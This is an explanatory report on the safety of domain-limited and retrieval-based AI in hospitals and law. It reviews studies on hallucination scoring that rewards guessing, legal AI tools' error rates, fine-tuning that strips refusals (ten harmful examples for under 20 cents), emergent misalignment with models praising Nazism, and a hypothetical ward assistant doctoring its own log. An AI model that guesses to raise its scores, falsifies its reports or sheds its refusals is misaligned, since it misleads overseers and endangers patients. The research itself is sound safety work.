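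The newer proof relies on the idea that producing a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one. It gives a lower limit on the model's error rate:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

The misclassification rate is how often the model's probabilities would sort a statement wrongly, on a test where half the statements are valid and half are errors. The term in brackets compares the number of possible valid answers to a question with the number of possible wrong ones. δ measures miscalibration, which is roughly how far the model's probabilities are from the actual frequencies. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

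For a birthday the model never saw, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". The model can do no better than chance at telling a true date from a false one, so its misclassification rate is about one half. The lower limit is then 2 × 0.5 − 2/364 − δ, or about 99% if δ is close to zero.

This doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered a fixed set of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Pretraining doesn't produce such a program because it would imitate the training text poorly. Later stages of training could, in principle, teach a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer.

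### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but can't lower it.

Suppose two models take a 100-question test, and both know the answers to 60 questions. On the other 40, the cautious model says "I don't know", while the other model guesses and gets a quarter right.

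| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if each error costs 1 | Score if each error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Guesser | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 | −20 |

Under the usual scoring, the model that guesses scores ten points higher, even though it makes 30 false statements. No hospital would prefer that model if the false statements were made-up drug doses.

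Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each test and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above t. The penalty is one point at a threshold of 50% and nine points at 90%. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm an error causes, but that depends on who is using the model and for what, so Kalai and colleagues settle for a threshold that everyone can see.

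The SimpleQA results for OpenAI's two small models, given in the previous section, show the same effect. o4-mini has slightly higher ordinary accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini. But if one point were deducted for each error, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Such scoring provably favours guessing. It is less clear how much of today's hallucination it causes, because that depends on how hard developers train towards benchmark scores, which Kalai and colleagues didn't measure. The improvement in gpt-5-thinking-mini suggests that a developer can reduce guessing even while most public tests reward it.

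Adding search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, so a model trained to guess will still tend to do so when the search finds nothing useful. LLRX describes a test in which reviewers asked AI tools about contracts with missing information, such as a blacked-out liability limit. The tools made up an answer instead of indicating that the information was missing.

Sorting errors by cause makes it easier to see what each method can do about them:

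| Cause | Example on the ward | Retrieval | Grounding check | Scoring that penalises errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model never learned the dose of a rare drug | Helps if the handbook covers the drug | Can flag a dose that isn't in the handbook | Makes "I don't know" more likely |
| Failed retrieval | The search returns the adult page for a child | Needs a better search | Passes an answer that matches the wrong page | Helps only if the model notices the mismatch |
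| Faulty source | The handbook has a misprint | May introduce the error | Passes the misprint | Little help |
| Misreading | The model takes a daily total for a single dose | Little help | Can flag the mismatch | Little help if the model is confident |
| Guessing | The page gives no dose for infants, and the model supplies one | Leaves fewer gaps to fill | Can flag the unsupported dose | Reduces it directly |

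### Legal tools advertised as free of hallucinations

The best-known test of these methods in commercial products comes from law. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said in early 2024 that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Neither company published evidence for its claim.

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before testing, so they couldn't later pick questions that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation. Seventy had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. Another grader, working independently on 48 of the answers, agreed with the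 original grade 85% of the time.

An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without citing authority.

| Tool (spring 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
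| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

With 202 questions, these rates are uncertain by roughly five to seven percentage points either way. The tools clearly hallucinated, but less often than GPT-4, a general model, which hallucinated on 43% of the same questions when answering without any documents, according to LLRX's report on the study.

The comparison between Westlaw and GPT-4 is the closest thing here to a test of one system with and without retrieval, because Westlaw's tool appears to have been built on GPT-4. Westlaw's hallucination rate was about a quarter lower than GPT-4's. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which may have encouraged it to guess. Westlaw's answers were also long, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single false statement made the whole answer count as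 hallucinated.

Some of the improvement over GPT-4 came from giving fewer complete answers. Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only guides written by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, left 62% of the questions without a complete answer, and nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. Magesh and colleagues found that the answers the two Thomson Reuters tools did give were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

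Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of Westlaw's. Westlaw's main problem was faulty reasoning about the text, which contributed to 61% of its hallucinations. In one answer, Westlaw reported that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in the game *Second Life*, when the court was only describing what the game's owner had announced. Better retrieval would probably have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw.

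### The vendors' replies

The first version of the study didn't include Westlaw's main AI tool because Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that the company gave them access after the study came out, and that the tool did badly.

Mike Dahn, who ran product management for Westlaw, replied for Thomson Reuters that the company's own tests had found about 90% accuracy on customers' real questions. Dahn thought that the study included types of question the company rarely or never saw. This is a fair objection to the size of the study's error rate, because Magesh and colleagues made their questions hard on purpose and didn't claim to estimate the error rate in everyday use. They were testing whether RAG had solved hallucination, as the advertising suggested, and a difficult test is reasonable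 for that purpose. Outsiders can't check the internal tests behind Thomson Reuters' 90% figure.

LexisNexis told a reporter that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate, according to Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*. The company also used the study as publicity. Its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* stressed that Lexis+ AI was accurate more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI. It also said the company promised "not perfection" but only that all linked citations were free of hallucinations. In practice, this means the link leads to a real document, so the case attributed to Judge Wilgarten would meet the promise.

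Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, argued that the harm errors cause matters more than how often they occur. A wrong footnote under a correct answer does little harm, because a lawyer who reads the cited case will notice. Dahn admitted that entirely wrong answers are more dangerous but said they were quite rare. Customers had by then asked the tool more than 1.5 million questions. At 90% accuracy, around 150,000 answers would be inaccurate, so it matters a great deal whether lawyers check. Dahn wrote that lawyers would have to check every answer even if the error rate were 1%.

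Magesh and colleagues were more worried about subtle errors, because a lawyer can find them only by reading and understanding the source. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had encountered such errors and said the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools often cite cases that don't support the stated principle.

### Newer tools and models

All of those measurements are from spring 2024. Magesh and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in 2025, but it covers the same tools. LexisNexis released a successor, Protégé, in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel followed in August, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?*.

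A randomised trial with 127 law students, described in LLRX's review, comes closer to measuring harm because it examined the work people produced with the tools. Students using Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, made about as many hallucination errors as students without AI. Students using o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model without retrieval, wrote better analysis but introduced hallucinations. Both groups worked much faster. This is good evidence that retrieval can help people work faster with AI without adding false citations.

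By mid-2025, the gap between legal and general tools had closed in at least one test. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared ChatGPT and three specialised legal products on 200 questions about US law. LLRX reports accuracy of 80% for ChatGPT, 78–81% for the legal tools and 69% for lawyers working without AI. ChatGPT was searching the web, which is also a form of retrieval, so the result is little evidence against retrieval. It does suggest that a specialised product wasn't needed to get the benefit. The test didn't include LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing.

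The evidence from 2026 is patchier. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that citation hallucinations did not consistently fall across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. This is compatible with the large improvements that OpenAI and Google DeepMind report on their own factual tests, because a model can get better at general questions, or at using web search, without getting better at legal citations. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a survey of tests of legal AI, warns that the tests measure different tasks and that each covers particular tools at one point in time. OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5.1, so the results in *Commit or Abstain?* don't establish how well its latest models cite cases.

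Comparing figures from different tests can also mislead. *Commit or Abstain?* compares the 17–33% for legal tools with a rate of at least 58% for general models, but the 58% comes from an earlier study that used different questions. On the questions used to test the legal tools, a general model's rate was 43%, so the legal tools' benefit looks considerably smaller.

AI hallucinations still turn up in court. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving them, including 1,264 from 2026. More lawyers and litigants now use AI, and more people are looking for its mistakes, so the count can rise even if models are improving. When the total was a little over 400, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) noted that most of the reported incidents came from consumer chatbots rather than legal research platforms. This is consistent with retrieval helping, but it may only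 mean that more people use the chatbots.

The newer legal products can also produce errors. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel. A buyer can't judge from one brief how often this happens.

### When the error is the harm

The tests are good evidence that retrieval reduces factual errors, though the reduction varies a lot between products. Retrieval therefore protects people when a factual error directly causes harm, such as a tenfold overdose or a case lost over an invented precedent. The hospital may benefit more than the lawyers did, because a dose is often a single entry on one page, while a legal question can require weighing several cases. The hospital would have to test this with its own questions and handbook.

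The same mechanism gives no reason to expect less misuse. Retrieval changes the documents in the model's input, but not how the model was trained to respond to a poisoner's request. A grounding check won't stop the answer if the handbook supports every statement in it. Extra documents can still affect whether a model agrees to a harmful request, but An and colleagues found that they often made the model more likely to agree.

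Penalising wrong answers in training is somewhat different because it changes the model. A model that stops giving confident guesses about doses has become more honest in one respect. But that training doesn't reward the assistant for reporting its own mistakes to the hospital committee. A grounding check won't expose the doctored log either, because it examines only the statements in a text, and every entry left in the log may be true.

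## What limiting a model to one domain fixes, and what it does not

Since retrieval does nothing about the poisoner or the doctored log, the vendor of the ward assistant might instead offer the reassurance that the product is built only for medicine. That could mean any of four things. The vendor may have fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on medical text. It may have added a filter that rejects questions about other subjects. It may have limited the assistant's tools and permissions, so that it can read the drug handbook but can't order drugs. Or it may check each answer against formal rules, such as a maximum dose per kilogram of body weight.

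| Constraint | What it restricts | Harm it could prevent on the ward | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on medical data | Nothing directly; it changes what the model knows and how it tends to answer | Wrong doses that come from ignorance of medicine | Questions on any subject, including harmful ones |
| Topic filter | Topic | Use of the terminal for unrelated harm, such as writing malware | The poisoner's question, which is about medicines |
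| Limits on tools and permissions | Action | An order for the wrong drug that no person approved | Bad advice that a person acts on |
| Rule checks | Output | A dose above the written maximum | Anything that no rule covers |

Fine-tuning a model on medicine hardly restricts it, because the model keeps most of what it learned before. A rule check is probably the most direct fix for the tenfold overdose, since a dose that large would exceed almost any sensible maximum. The check would miss a dose that is under the maximum but too high for a particular child, and it depends on someone having entered the child's weight correctly.

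### Whether specialised models are safer

Before releasing a chat model, developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests. Later fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, to make the answers in the new training data more likely, but the standard procedure includes nothing to protect the refusals.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of ordinary requests and helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

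| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may forget their safety training, or that training a model to be helpful conflicts with training it to refuse. Mixing 250 examples of refusals into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to 21.8%, and using 1,000 examples did no better. People can remove the refusals much more thoroughly if they try. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, made it answer nearly any harmful request.

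Alpaca and Dolly are general datasets, so this experiment didn't test specialisation. Later studies did, and their results vary. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, compared two Qwen3 models with versions that had extra medical training. The smaller model's safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 and the larger one's from 6.40 to 4.85. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medically fine-tuned Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on every safety-relevant measure, including how it handled contradictions. The extra training apparently made the model less reliable at medical work.

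The broadest paired comparison is less alarming. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 medical models with the general models they were built from, and found no significant overall safety advantage for the medical models. *TRIDENT* (2025), a benchmark for finance, medicine and law, found that several specialised models, particularly in law and finance, had the lowest safety scores. But ranking different models can't show whether specialisation or a weaker starting model caused the low scores.

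Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, fine-tuned three small models on healthcare, legal and financial data, then tested them with 200 harmful requests. Among the models that had safety training, the share of requests that succeeded rose by 3.3 percentage points on average. The largest rise, about ten points, was in Gemma-2 2B after healthcare training. Three methods for preserving safety during fine-tuning failed to reduce this share, and one of them raised it by almost ten points on average.

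The same study shows how easily a scoring error can distort such results. The scoring program searched for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" with a straight apostrophe. One model wrote curly apostrophes, so the program counted many of its refusals as successful attacks. Until Paramkusham found the mistake, the measured attack success rate for that model was several times too high, and its safety seemed to have collapsed.

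*FinGuard* (2026) describes a counterexample, a model that detects breaches of financial regulations. After financial training, it scored slightly higher at detecting harmful text in general than the Qwen3-8B model it was built on, with 81.0 against 79.2 for users' questions and 82.4 against 79.6 for answers. Of the four guard models with general safety training in the comparison, only Qwen3Guard did better than FinGuard on both measures. However, recognising harmful text is a different skill from refusing to write it.

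Domain training seems to weaken refusals anywhere from hardly at all to fairly badly, depending on the model and the method. There is little evidence that it makes a model harder to misuse. The hospital should therefore ask for refusal tests of the fine-tuned model itself, and not accept results for the original general model as a substitute.

### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Weaker refusals are a misuse problem, but in February 2025 researchers reported that narrow training could also cause misalignment, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues give the fullest account in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asks for ordinary help and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without saying so.

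As expected, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also changed in ways unrelated to code. The researchers asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another model to judge the answers. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including praise for Nazi ideology and the opinion that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to these questions. After the same training, the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time.

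Betley and colleagues ran three controls. They trained one model on secure code and another to comply with harmful requests. They trained a third on the same insecure code, but with the user asking for it, for instance for a class on security. None of the controls produced similar behaviour. The third is the most informative, because only the apparent reason for the insecure code had changed. They therefore suspect that the intent implied by the examples matters, as well as their content.

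The models trained on insecure code mostly still refused openly harmful requests, so a hospital that tested only refusals could miss the problem. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also reproduced emergent misalignment with risky financial advice, but a standard jailbreak test gave no strong sign of it.

Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, which is closer to the hospital example. But the secure-code control suggests that good examples from a narrow domain don't have this effect, and a larger study supports this. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets they also trained on the same prompts with good answers, and those models barely changed. A hospital that trains on accurate data therefore faces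 less risk than one that trains on years of unchecked answers. Even unchecked answers may not cause the effect if only a few are wrong. In one set of experiments that Betley and colleagues describe, at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared.

Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, on questions from outside the training domain. They expressed each change as a share of the room the model had left to get worse:

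shift = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 50% of test cases before training and 75% afterwards, the shift is 0.25 ÷ 0.5, or 0.5. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the shifts ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost nearly seven points on capability tests, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. The fine-tuning method left parts of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture untouched, which may explain why so little changed. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

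The same study shows that the eight original questions can miss changes in behaviour. Averaged across the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Of the many pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates of misaligned answers to the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

### Competing explanations and doubtful cures

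A leading explanation of emergent misalignment is that models learn from their original training text to imitate many kinds of character, some of them malicious, and that bad examples strengthen the malicious ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a pattern of internal activity, labelled a "toxic persona", that researchers can turn up or down to make a model more or less misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) amplified such patterns in well-behaved models and got misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Suppressing the patterns in misaligned models brought those models back almost to normal. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the relevant structure is already in the model before it is trained on bad examples.

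These interventions are good evidence that the features influence behaviour, but they don't settle why training on one bad habit strengthens a whole character. One proposal is that a broadly bad model is easier to learn than one that is bad in only one way. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to see whether a model could learn the narrow task just as well but stay better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) treats the effect as ordinary generalisation from data and criticises the reliance on tools that look inside the model. These accounts may well be compatible. As Domingues and colleagues point out, each rests on a different mix of data, models and training methods, so nobody has yet tested them properly against one another.

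In early results, a small amount of harmless training seemed to reverse the damage. Rao and colleagues also saw a large improvement at first, from just 40 examples of safe financial advice. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports a finding from earlier work that common remedies, including further training on harmless data, can hide the misalignment from general tests while leaving it intact on prompts that resemble the bad training data. If a vendor had fine-tuned a model on poor medical advice and then tried to repair it, the model could pass the eight questions and still be misaligned on the ward. The hospital's tests should therefore include medical conversations in the style of the training data.

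In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. But Betley and colleagues warn that their own tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

### Polaris, a "safety-focused" medical system

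Hippocratic AI, an American company, sells a system that telephones patients about matters such as medicines, test results and appointments, but isn't meant to diagnose. *Polaris* (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024), written entirely by people at the company, describes it as the first "safety-focused" system of its kind. The system combines several of the constraints above. One model holds the conversation, specialist models check details such as whether a dose is too high, and another decides when to transfer the call to a human nurse.

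One test shows what the specialists add. A tester playing a patient reported taking 100 mg of doxylamine, an antihistamine, which was above the recommended daily maximum of 75 mg. Polaris transferred the call to a nurse. In the same situation, GPT-4 suggested mentioning the dose to a doctor and then asked about blood sugar.

For the main evaluation, the company recruited more than 1,100 nurses and 130 physicians to play patients and rate the calls. They completed over 3,475 conversations long enough to count. Sixty of the nurses also spoke with human nurses who had the same patient information.

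| Medical advice in the call | Human nurses, rated by nurses | Polaris, rated by nurses | Polaris, rated by physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing incorrect | 81.16% | 96.94% | 96.20% |
| Incorrect, no harm | 14.72% | 1.74% | 2.19% |
| Risk of minor harm | 4.12% | 1.28% | 1.46% |
| Risk of severe harm | 0.00% | 0.04% | 0.15% |

This is much better evidence than an exam score, because clinicians judged whole conversations and graded the potential harm. Polaris made far fewer errors than the nurses overall. The figures for severe harm are too small to compare, since 0.04% of these conversations is about one call, and the nurses had far fewer conversations.

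Two years later, the company reported in *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) that a newer version, Polaris 4, gave correct advice in 99.90% of calls. Licensed clinicians judged all the remaining errors harmless. The same table gives 81.16% for human clinicians, which is the nurses' result from 2024. The comparison is weak because the nurses' result comes from role-played calls in which testers were told to add complexity, while the company says Polaris 4's comes from live calls with patients. The table also lists the first Polaris at 93.23%, lower than either of its 2024 figures, so the rows probably come from different tests.

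A more useful comparison in the 2026 paper sets the full system against its main model working alone:

| Error rate | GPT-4o | Polaris main model alone | Full Polaris 4 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 10.9% | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Transfer to a human | 15.0% | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| Booking appointments | 23.1% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| Recognising medical speech | 12.8% | 7.3% | 7.3% |

The main model alone is close to the baseline that a good safety claim needs. The company credits the improvement to independent checks. For example, after booking an appointment, the system can query the hospital's scheduler to confirm that the booking exists and correct it during the call. The last row shows that the extra models made no difference to misheard words. The company ran these evaluations itself, so a buyer would want an outside team to repeat them.

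The evaluations cover several real harms, including wrong advice, missed emergencies and disclosing records to the wrong person. In the 2024 test, however, the clinicians played patients who wanted to manage their illnesses, so a high score is no evidence of how the model would respond to a caller who wants to poison a patient.

Polaris also writes the summary of each call that the care team reads, much as the ward assistant writes its own log. Mukherjee and colleagues note that the team can also have the full transcript. In the newer version, a separate model compares documents with the whole call. The transcript is the stronger safeguard if the telephone system records it automatically, because the model then cannot leave anything out.

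### The case for taking away the ability to act

That safeguard illustrates the strongest argument for constraint, which is that it can work without anyone knowing what the model is inclined to do. The hospital can't easily train an assistant never to falsify a log, or confirm that it has succeeded, but it can have the server record every answer and deny the assistant permission to edit the record. If the permissions work as intended, the assistant can't alter the log, whether it is misaligned, mistaken or under an intruder's control.

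Advocates of narrow or tool-like AI extend this argument to far more powerful systems. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers could build advanced AI as a tool, like a map program that shows a route and leaves the driving to a person. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed getting the benefits of advanced AI from many specialised services with bounded tasks, instead of from one general agent that pursues its own long-term goals. If that works, people could cure diseases and design better machines without first working out how to align such an agent.

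How much protection a domain limit gives depends on what the system can do with its remaining actions. Nakao and Takemoto tested 72 models as controllers of a simulated hospital robot with only 11 skills, such as moving to a place or picking up an object. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions, and on average the models violated medical ethics in response to 54.4% of them. None of the skills was specifically for hurting people, but a robot that can bring a patient water can also block a nurse from reaching the patient, and one that can deliver medicine can deliver it to the wrong bed. The median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for models with public weights, although all had the same 11 skills. The restriction ruled out some harms, but many others depended on whether the model refused.

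A tool without permission to act can still do harm through the person who uses it. A poisoner only needs the assistant to name a drug, not to order it. Nurses might also start approving the assistant's suggestions without reading them, and requiring human approval would then prevent very little harm.

Permissions also tend to grow, because a system that can do more is more useful. At WellSpan Health, a hospital group, Hippocratic AI's assistant began by answering routine questions about opening hours and parking. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, it later began scheduling urgent and routine appointments, and came to handle more than half of all appointments patients made by phone. Expanding its role may have been sensible, given the staff shortage there, but a safety case based on what a system can't do needs revision every time someone gives it a new permission.

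A model limited to one domain can still be dangerous, and biological design tools are the clearest example. These models are trained on data such as protein or genetic sequences, and researchers use them to propose new sequences, for instance when developing medicines and vaccines. Many can't hold a conversation, operate other software or do anything outside their subject. But the same ability might help a skilled person who intends harm to make something dangerous. How much it would help is uncertain, because the person would still have to turn a design into a weapon, but the harm could be catastrophic. The Californian law and the European code described earlier both cover biological weapons, but the law applies to the most advanced models and the code to general-purpose models, so a specialised biology tool could fall outside both.

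Limiting such a tool to its own subject doesn't reduce this risk, because the risk comes from the subject itself. It is more promising to restrict who may use the tool and which data its developers train it on. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen customers' requests, whichever tool produced the design.

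## Testing whether retrieval makes harmful answers rarer

Many people expect a model that answers from vetted documents to be safer as well as more accurate. For example, a drug handbook contains no advice on poisoning people, so an assistant told to answer only from the handbook should give none. The hospital can test this by giving the same model the same harmful requests with and without the handbook, and counting the harmful answers in each case.

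Researchers have run versions of this test on dozens of models. Retrieval usually made harmful answers more common, though the size of the effect varied widely and some models barely changed.

### With and without Wikipedia

An and colleagues, working with Bloomberg, tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions in 16 categories, such as malware, fraud and physical harm. Each model answered every question twice, first from its own knowledge and then with five paragraphs from Wikipedia and an instruction to use only those. The instructions were otherwise almost identical. Another model, Llama Guard 2, classified the answers as safe or unsafe.

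With documents, the share of unsafe answers rose markedly in eight of the 11 models. For Llama-3-8B, it rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of categories with unsafe answers rose from seven to all 16.

The obvious explanation is that Wikipedia supplied the harmful answers. The researchers checked this with two AI judges and some manual review, and found harmful answers in only 5.3% of the sets of paragraphs. They then calculated the rate of unsafe answers separately for safe and unsafe sets:

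| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Documents with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Nearly all the sets were safe, so the safe sets account for 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers. The last column is harder to interpret because the harmful paragraphs appeared for particular questions, mostly about malware, that the models may have been more likely to answer anyway.

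A safe document can lead to a harmful answer in at least two ways. Sometimes the model repurposed what it read, as when it used paragraphs about countering climate change denial to write a misleading speech. The model also tended to add material from memory, which contributed to harmful answers. In one case that the researchers print in full, nearly all the harmful advice came from memory. They suspect that safety training teaches models to refuse plain questions but doesn't prepare them to summarise documents safely. That would explain why a model gives advice it would otherwise withhold, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

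Some of the "unsafe" answers would be fine in the right setting. The 16 categories include unauthorised legal advice, tailored financial advice and unauthorised medical advice, so an assistant that answered a nurse's question about a dose might count as unsafe. An and colleagues acknowledge that the right definition of "unsafe" depends on the use. This can't explain the whole result, since Llama-3-8B got worse in every category, but the hospital should still write its own list of harmful requests instead of using the paper's.

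### A model that only looked safe

Gemma-7B seemed resistant to the effect. To find out why, the researchers gave all the models 445 harmless questions along with paragraphs that contained the answers. Gemma answered 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, often because it misclassified the paragraphs as irrelevant. The other ten models answered 64–78% correctly and refused fewer than 5%.

Gemma's low rate of unsafe answers was therefore at least partly due to its failure to read the retrieved documents. A vendor who fixed that problem might also remove the safety. Without the harmless questions, Gemma would have looked like one of the best models to use with retrieval.

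The researchers also repeated the harmless questions with randomly chosen paragraphs. A model that used only its documents should have got every answer wrong. Phi-3-Medium got 28.8% right, so it was answering from memory despite the instruction. This weakens the argument about vetted documents, because vetting the handbook doesn't vet what the model already knows.

### Separating the answer from the topic

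A model can look safe because the search missed the harmful documents, so for RAG-Safety-Bench, Indira Saravanan and Fraser chose which documents the models received. They asked five open models 346 harmful questions in 20 categories under four conditions: no documents, a document containing the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents.

The table shows the share of harmful questions that each model answered accurately, meaning that its answer included at least some of the specific harmful content in a reference answer.

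| Model | No documents | Answer present | Same topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |

Every model answered far more accurately when the documents contained the answer. An accurate answer isn't always harmful, since it may only describe a historical event, so three AI judges also rated harm by majority vote. In all five models, harmful answers were most common when the documents contained the answer. When the documents were only on the same topic, the rate of harmful answers was roughly the same as with no documents, or lower, in Gemma, Llama and Ministral, but slightly higher in Phi and considerably higher in Qwen.

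These results support one of An and colleagues' main points, that a safety test without documents doesn't show how a model will behave with them. Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents and the least safe with relevant ones. But the results also limit the claim that safe documents make models dangerous, because that clearly happened in only one of the five.

The difference may come partly from the questions. An and colleagues included requests to write something, such as a speech, which a model can often do from memory. The questions in RAG-Safety-Bench require specific facts from particular Wikipedia articles. If the model never learned the fact, reading about the same topic won't help it much.

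A drug handbook is probably fairly close to the condition with the answer present. It warns nurses about overdoses and dangerous combinations, and the same warnings could help a poisoner. Vetting wouldn't remove these warnings, because nurses need them.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser had expected that models better at using harmless documents would also give more harmful answers when the answer was present in the documents. Instead, they found a negative correlation of −0.70. But this correlation is based on five models, and with so few, chance alone would produce one at least this strong nearly one time in five, so it's weak evidence that more capable models are safer with documents.

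### Refusing and not knowing

Harmful answers were rarest when the models were given random documents. This is less encouraging for retrieval than it seems, because the models were mostly reporting that the documents didn't contain the information. For example, Phi-4 was asked about a method of killing described in an extremist text. Without documents, it declined because the request was harmful. When given documents about gardening, it said that they didn't mention the subject.

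Both answers would count as equally safe under an ordinary refusal score. But the second refusal depends on information being missing from the documents. If the hospital adds a toxicology manual next year, the assistant may start answering, even with the same model. The hospital therefore needs to record whether the assistant refused and why.

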